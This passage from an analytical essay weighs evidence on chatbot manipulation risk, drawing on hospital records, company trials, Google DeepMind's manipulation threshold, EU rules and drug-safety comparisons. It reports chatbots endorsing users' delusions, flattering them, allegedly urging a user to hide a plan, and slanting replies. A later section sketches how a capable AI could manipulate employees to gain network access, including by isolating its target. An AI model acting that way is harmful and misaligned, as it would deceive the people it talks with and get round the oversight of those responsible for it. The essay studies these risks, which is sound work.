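But the window lasted only three days. After GPT-4o's original release, Vanderbilt's records contain about one new case of AI psychosis per month, so three days would contain about 0.1 cases on average. Even a tenfold increase would have added only about one case. Withdrawing a chatbot can also cause distress. Kirk and colleagues describe reports of users who suffered when an outage or a change in service separated them from an AI companion, but they call this evidence circumstantial. Users who get worse after a company removes a chatbot may be missing it, so their decline would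 not show that the chatbot had been good for them.

Company data covers far more people than any trial. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, users asked whom or what to vote for. An outside researcher could not have learned how often people raise these subjects from a survey experiment, because everyone in it discusses the assigned subject.

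The main weakness is that a company decides which questions to ask, which results to publish and who can check them. Its records also end when the conversation ends. To find out whether someone went to a hospital or recovered, researchers would have to link conversations to medical records, which would normally require the person's consent.

### Experiments that companies run on their users

Some people think holding academics to strict rules is a double standard. Companies constantly give different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. A company can make its chatbot warmer or more agreeable for hundreds of millions of people without asking a review board, because the federal regulations do not cover most research that companies fund themselves. On this view, forbidding a university to run a similar test on a few hundred people protects almost nobody and leaves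 the results with the companies.

A company that releases an untested change to everyone exposes more people than one that first tries it on a small random group, yet the public often objects more to the experiment. Swissinfo reports that Facebook was criticized in 2014 for secretly changing what users saw in their news feeds to test the effect on their moods. The company later admitted that it had handled the study in the wrong way. The public learned of the experiment because the researchers published it, so companies may have learned from the criticism to keep their results private.

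But the lack of review at companies is a better reason to introduce it there than to abandon it at universities. *The Belmont Report* says that any activity with an element of research should undergo review, even if it also has other purposes. Companies can do this voluntarily, as Google DeepMind did when its internal ethics board reviewed its trial of personalization. However, an internal board is less independent than an outside one because its members work for the company that wants the results.

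The comparison also fits the Zurich experiment poorly. People who open ChatGPT know they are using a company's AI, even if they do not know which version. But members of r/changemyview had joined a forum that banned undisclosed AI, and the researchers had an AI pose as a rape survivor there. The double-standard argument supports academic tests of chatbots that companies already offer the public, but not passing an AI off as a person.

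It also supports asking companies to randomize the safeguards they already plan to introduce. OpenAI says its October 2025 update reduced undesirable replies in mental health conversations. It could have given that update to a random 1% of its users a few weeks before everyone else. With 800 million weekly users, that would have been 8 million people, more than twenty times as many as the calculation above requires for each group. An outside board could have reviewed the plan and decided how strong the early evidence had to be before everyone received the update.

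## Which evidence predicts which manipulation risk

People use the phrase "manipulation risk" for at least four dangers. A company could secretly steer its users' opinions. A campaign could openly use chatbots to persuade the public. A chatbot could harm a vulnerable user without anyone intending it. And a highly capable AI system could spend months trying to influence one person, such as an official whose approval it needs.

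To win a referendum, a campaign needs a small effect on very many people, so the average effect matters most. Parents want to know how badly a chatbot could affect their own child. A study that measures average effects can therefore be a good guide to the risk of a campaign swaying a vote, but it is a poor guide to the risk for a particular child.

### Covert steering by a company

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball. Velez and colleagues use the episode to illustrate the common fear that a company could influence millions of people by changing a chatbot's instructions. Users noticed almost at once, so the episode failed as covert persuasion.

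The eight-week basic-income trial is the closest evidence on this danger because it tested such a change during ordinary use. The chatbot mentioned the policy in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and opinions barely moved. Pushing harder would have made the replies less appealing to users, according to a model that predicts their preferences. When the researchers replayed 437 opening messages with the instructions for open persuasion, the openly persuasive replies scored 0.41 SD lower. Outside auditors could also send a chatbot the same questions every week and look for a sudden political slant.

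The trial probably overstates what the same instructions would do in an election, because more people have already made up their minds on a divisive issue. It may understate what a determined company could do, because the researchers relied on written instructions. A company could also train its model to persuade, have it search slanted sources, or tilt every political answer slightly for years. Velez and colleagues point out that a broad slant would give auditors more to find, but an eight-week trial can't show how far the slant would move opinions.

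Even a small effect could decide a close vote. Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum and 4 million of them use the same chatbot. Suppose also that the chatbot raises support among its users by 1 percentage point, the trial's estimate for a hypothetical vote:

4,000,000 × 0.01 = 40,000 votes

Each changed vote adds one to one side and takes one from the other, so the margin moves by 80,000 votes, or 0.8% of the total. The true effect could be zero, since the estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

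### Open persuasion at scale

Political survey experiments measure the effect of one openly persuasive conversation, much like one a campaign would offer voters. They don't measure how many voters would choose to have that conversation, because the researchers pay people to talk. Velez and colleagues therefore conclude that survey experiments "likely overstate the persuasive risk" that AI poses to democracies. A chatbot cannot force anyone into a political argument, and few people start one. On Velez and colleagues' own platform, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the 2026 midterm elections. The people who do raise politics are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

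Velez and colleagues cite a September 2026 article by Felix Simon, who studies AI and news, for the point that everyday use offers few opportunities for persuasion. In another essay, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that AI is nowhere near skewing elections and that a steady loss of trust in institutions is the greater danger. Survey experiments do not measure that loss.

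The argument from rarity is convincing for assistants such as ChatGPT, but a persuader can also start conversations elsewhere. The Zurich researchers took their AI to Reddit users who had invited counterarguments, and a campaign could message voters directly. Most voters would ignore the messages, but AI conversations are so cheap that this may not matter. If a campaign messaged 5 million voters and 2% replied, it would have 100,000 conversations. At ten minutes each, these would take human canvassers almost 17,000 hours. If one in 25 of those voters changed sides, as in the American election experiment, the campaign would gain about 4,000 votes, at least at first.

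A campaign that misleads people might not lose their trust. When Costello and colleagues had chatbots promote conspiracy theories, participants ended up with more trust in AI than participants whose chatbot had argued against the theory.

The survey experiments are therefore a good guide to what happens within a conversation and to which chatbots persuade best. Election forecasts based on them will be too high unless they also account for audience size, the fading of the effect, and rival campaigns using the same tools.

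### Unintended harm to vulnerable users

Some people think experiments understate this danger. Velez and colleagues say survey experiments might understate persuasion in general because they lack users' familiarity with their own chatbot, personalization and repetition. Ethics rules also keep the people at greatest risk out of the most dangerous conversations. On this view, the average effects are small because the experiments study people at lower risk, in short conversations with unfamiliar chatbots.

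Researchers have since tested several features missing from earlier experiments. Trials lasting from five days to two months varied the chatbot's warmth, memory and agreement with the user, and the average effects were mostly small. This is good evidence against the idea that a relationship with a chatbot makes almost anyone easy to manipulate. But it is weak evidence about someone with an emerging delusion who talks for ten hours a day with a chatbot that has all of these features at once, and the trials probably underestimate the effect on that person.

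Others argue that the crisis cases concern mental illness and product safety more than persuasive power. Most of the Vanderbilt patients had previously taken psychiatric medication, and nobody designed the chatbots in these cases to change their users' beliefs. Alexandre Hudon writes in Open Forum that such crises usually have several interacting causes. He worries about people replacing human support with a chatbot that cannot recognize when they are getting worse. Even an unpersuasive chatbot could fail in this way, so a test of persuasiveness would not detect the problem.

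How a company trains its model to respond to delusions seems to matter more than how persuasive the model is. In replays of delusional conversations, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than the older GPT-4o. If persuasive power were the main cause of these replies, the more advanced model would probably have endorsed delusions more often.

However, a product safety failure can also be a case of influence, as when ChatGPT allegedly asked Adam Raine to keep his plan hidden. Whether to call this manipulation depends partly on whether the term requires intent, though the danger to the user is the same either way. Some researchers reserve the term for deliberate attempts to get around a person's reasoning, which would exclude a chatbot that exploits loneliness only because its training rewarded agreement.

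Chat logs and hospital records are the best evidence on the risk of a crisis, since they include people whom the trials leave out. Hospital records could overstate or understate the risk, while news reports and lawsuits overstate how severe a typical case is. The sycophancy experiments help explain how a chatbot's agreement affects people, but not how often it leads to a crisis.

### A capable system working on one chosen person

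No experiment has tested anything close to an AI system that plans for months to get one person to do a particular thing. The experiments with elite debaters show how skilled AI already is at persuasion in a single conversation. The chat logs show how far someone's beliefs can move over months, but no one has shown that those chatbots were pursuing a plan.

The crisis cases could overstate or understate the risk of manipulation for a chosen official or engineer. They come from hundreds of millions of users and became known because they ended badly, whereas the chosen target is likely to be an ordinary person with skeptical colleagues. The attacker would also need the target to take a particular action, not just adopt any strange belief. On the other hand, a system with a goal could test different approaches and remember which ones worked. Human romance fraudsters do something similar, and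 some victims send their savings to a person they have never met, but fraudsters contact many people and concentrate on those who respond.

It therefore matters whether the system needs one particular person or any one of many. Suppose it needs access to a company's network, any of 200 employees could provide it, and it has only a 1% chance of success with each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

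1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

An average shift of 13 points on a policy scale is almost no help in judging whether that 1% is realistic. The calculation also assumes that nobody reports the attempt. If each employee had a 5% chance of reporting it, the company would almost certainly hear about it before the system had tried all 200. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s, people went along with a group's obviously wrong answer much less often when just one other person dissented. A manipulator would therefore have good reason to isolate its target, and talking with colleagues helps protect against manipulation.

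Existing experiments probably understate what such a system could do to a receptive person. For a person who is not receptive, it is unclear whether the experiments understate or overstate the effect.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google added harmful manipulation to its rules for severe risks from advanced models in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Version 3.1 of those rules, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), appeared on April 17, 2026. It was still the newest edition five months later, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). In October, the company was still assessing manipulation, with independent external tests, for the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026).

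A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts." The change must also be reasonably likely to cause severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory, and its definition gives no number for a substantial change.

In principle, this threshold can cover both average effects and rare outcomes. The word "systematically" suggests an effect on people in general. But expected harm also depends on how many people a model reaches. A one-in-a-million chance of death among 800 million users would mean 800 expected deaths, even though the average user would be unaffected.

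The threshold is narrower in practice because Google DeepMind lists manipulation under misuse, which means harm by people who exploit a model. A chatbot that worsens a user's delusion by agreeing too readily would fall outside the threshold, although other company policies may apply. Version 3.1 also has a lower threshold for significant but less than severe harm from chemical and biological weapons, but not from manipulation. The company can also consider whether rival models are just as capable and less well protected, since its own release would then add little risk. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

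The company's main published evidence is nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investments and dietary supplements. Over at least five exchanges, the model pursued a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to choose a riskier fund. One version had instructions to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, and another had instructions not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards. Participants then chose whether to back their final view with bonus money, for example by investing it, though the funds and supplements were fictitious.

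The researchers compared the odds that people in each group would change sides, become more convinced or act. If 20% of card readers and 33% of chatbot users changed sides, for example, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.49, an odds ratio of about 2. If the chatbot changed just one extra person in a thousand, however drastically, the ratio would be about 1.006, which would look like no effect. These tests therefore measure how common a change is and would miss rare, severe reactions.

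The model had the most influence on investment decisions and the least on supplements. In the policy conversations, it used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies when instructed to do so and in 8.8% without those instructions, but the two versions were about equally persuasive in most comparisons. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, although the researchers did not randomize individual tactics, and a model may use fear more when someone resists. Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect on people.

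Results in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Most other persuasion experiments used British or American participants, so their results may not apply well to other countries.

These experiments most closely match the risk of someone deploying a chatbot with a hidden goal for a single conversation. Comparing the chatbot with one-sided cards shows what conversation adds to written material, but probably understates the chatbot's total influence, since the cards persuade people too. Akbulut and colleagues name companionship, romance and mental health as areas for other tests. King (2026) cautions in the company's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that behavior in the lab does not necessarily predict behavior outside it. She adds that the company is exploring how to test discussions of deeply held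 personal beliefs ethically.

### OpenAI's rules and European law

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the categories it tracked in its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Google's rules. It said it would handle the risk in other ways, including by restricting political campaigning with its tools and investigating influence operations. A good argument for this approach is that investigators can see whether anyone is running a campaign and whom it reaches, which a laboratory test cannot show. The disadvantage is that no level of persuasive ability triggers extra safeguards before a model's release.

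OpenAI treats harm to vulnerable users separately. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. These tests examine a model's replies, so they can catch a dangerous answer in a single test conversation without measuring an average effect on people.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess their most advanced models for four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. A sample company framework from METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, lists manipulation alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It counts a risk as systemic only if it could cause large-scale harm. OpenAI signed the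 code, so it agreed to assess manipulation even though it had dropped persuasion from its own tracked categories.

The code's description of manipulation focuses on large populations and high-stakes decision-makers. This covers mass persuasion and attempts to manipulate an official, but poorly fits the manipulation of a lonely teenager. Signatories set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. They must also monitor models after release and report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to mental health. The code therefore considers capabilities before release and rare severe outcomes afterwards.

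Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability, when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Harm to one person can be enough, so a regulator would not need to show an average effect. Akbulut and colleagues could not ethically cause such harm, so they measured smaller changes. Evidence of significant harm will therefore mostly emerge after a system is released.

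### The comparison with drug safety

Drug regulators have long dealt with harms too rare for trials to detect. In 1998, American regulators approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhea in infants. In earlier trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed a dangerous bowel obstruction, compared with one of about 4,600 given a placebo. Chance could explain that difference. After approval, doctors reported more cases, a controlled study confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999. The risk was roughly 1 in 10,000. The makers of the next two vaccines ran trials with more than 60,000 infants each.

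It took trials to establish the vaccine's average benefit and case reports to raise a justified alarm. Hudon makes a similar comparison with thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. Case reports came before the formal studies that confirmed the danger, and the disaster led to modern systems for monitoring drugs. On this model, the chatbot crisis cases are warnings for researchers to test with controlled comparisons, and small average effects are no reason to dismiss the cases.

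The comparison fails partly because the right denominator for chatbots is unclear. The RotaShield investigators could estimate how many infants had received the vaccine, so they could calculate a rate of cases. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, but most never spend weeks discussing a delusion with it. Only the companies could count those who do, and Hudon notes that there is still no reliable estimate of how often harm occurs or whether it is increasing.

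Every dose of a vaccine also has nearly the same contents, whereas a chatbot conversation depends partly on what the user writes. Two people who spend 100 hours with the same chatbot may therefore have received very different treatments.

A rate based on recorded cases may also not apply to later versions of a chatbot. OpenAI, for example, replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default while hospitals were still recording cases. Google DeepMind's framework requires a full reassessment of a new version only if meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance could undermine the earlier case for its safety. An update that makes a chatbot more flattering but not more capable might not meet that test.

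In some respects, chatbots are easier to monitor than drugs. Companies have a record of each conversation unless the user deletes it, and they can withdraw a bad version within days.

This kind of surveillance detects only harms that somebody recognizes. Families can report suicides and doctors can report delusions, but a voter whose chatbot has given subtly slanted answers for two years has no symptom to report. Finding covert steering therefore depends on auditing what the chatbot writes.
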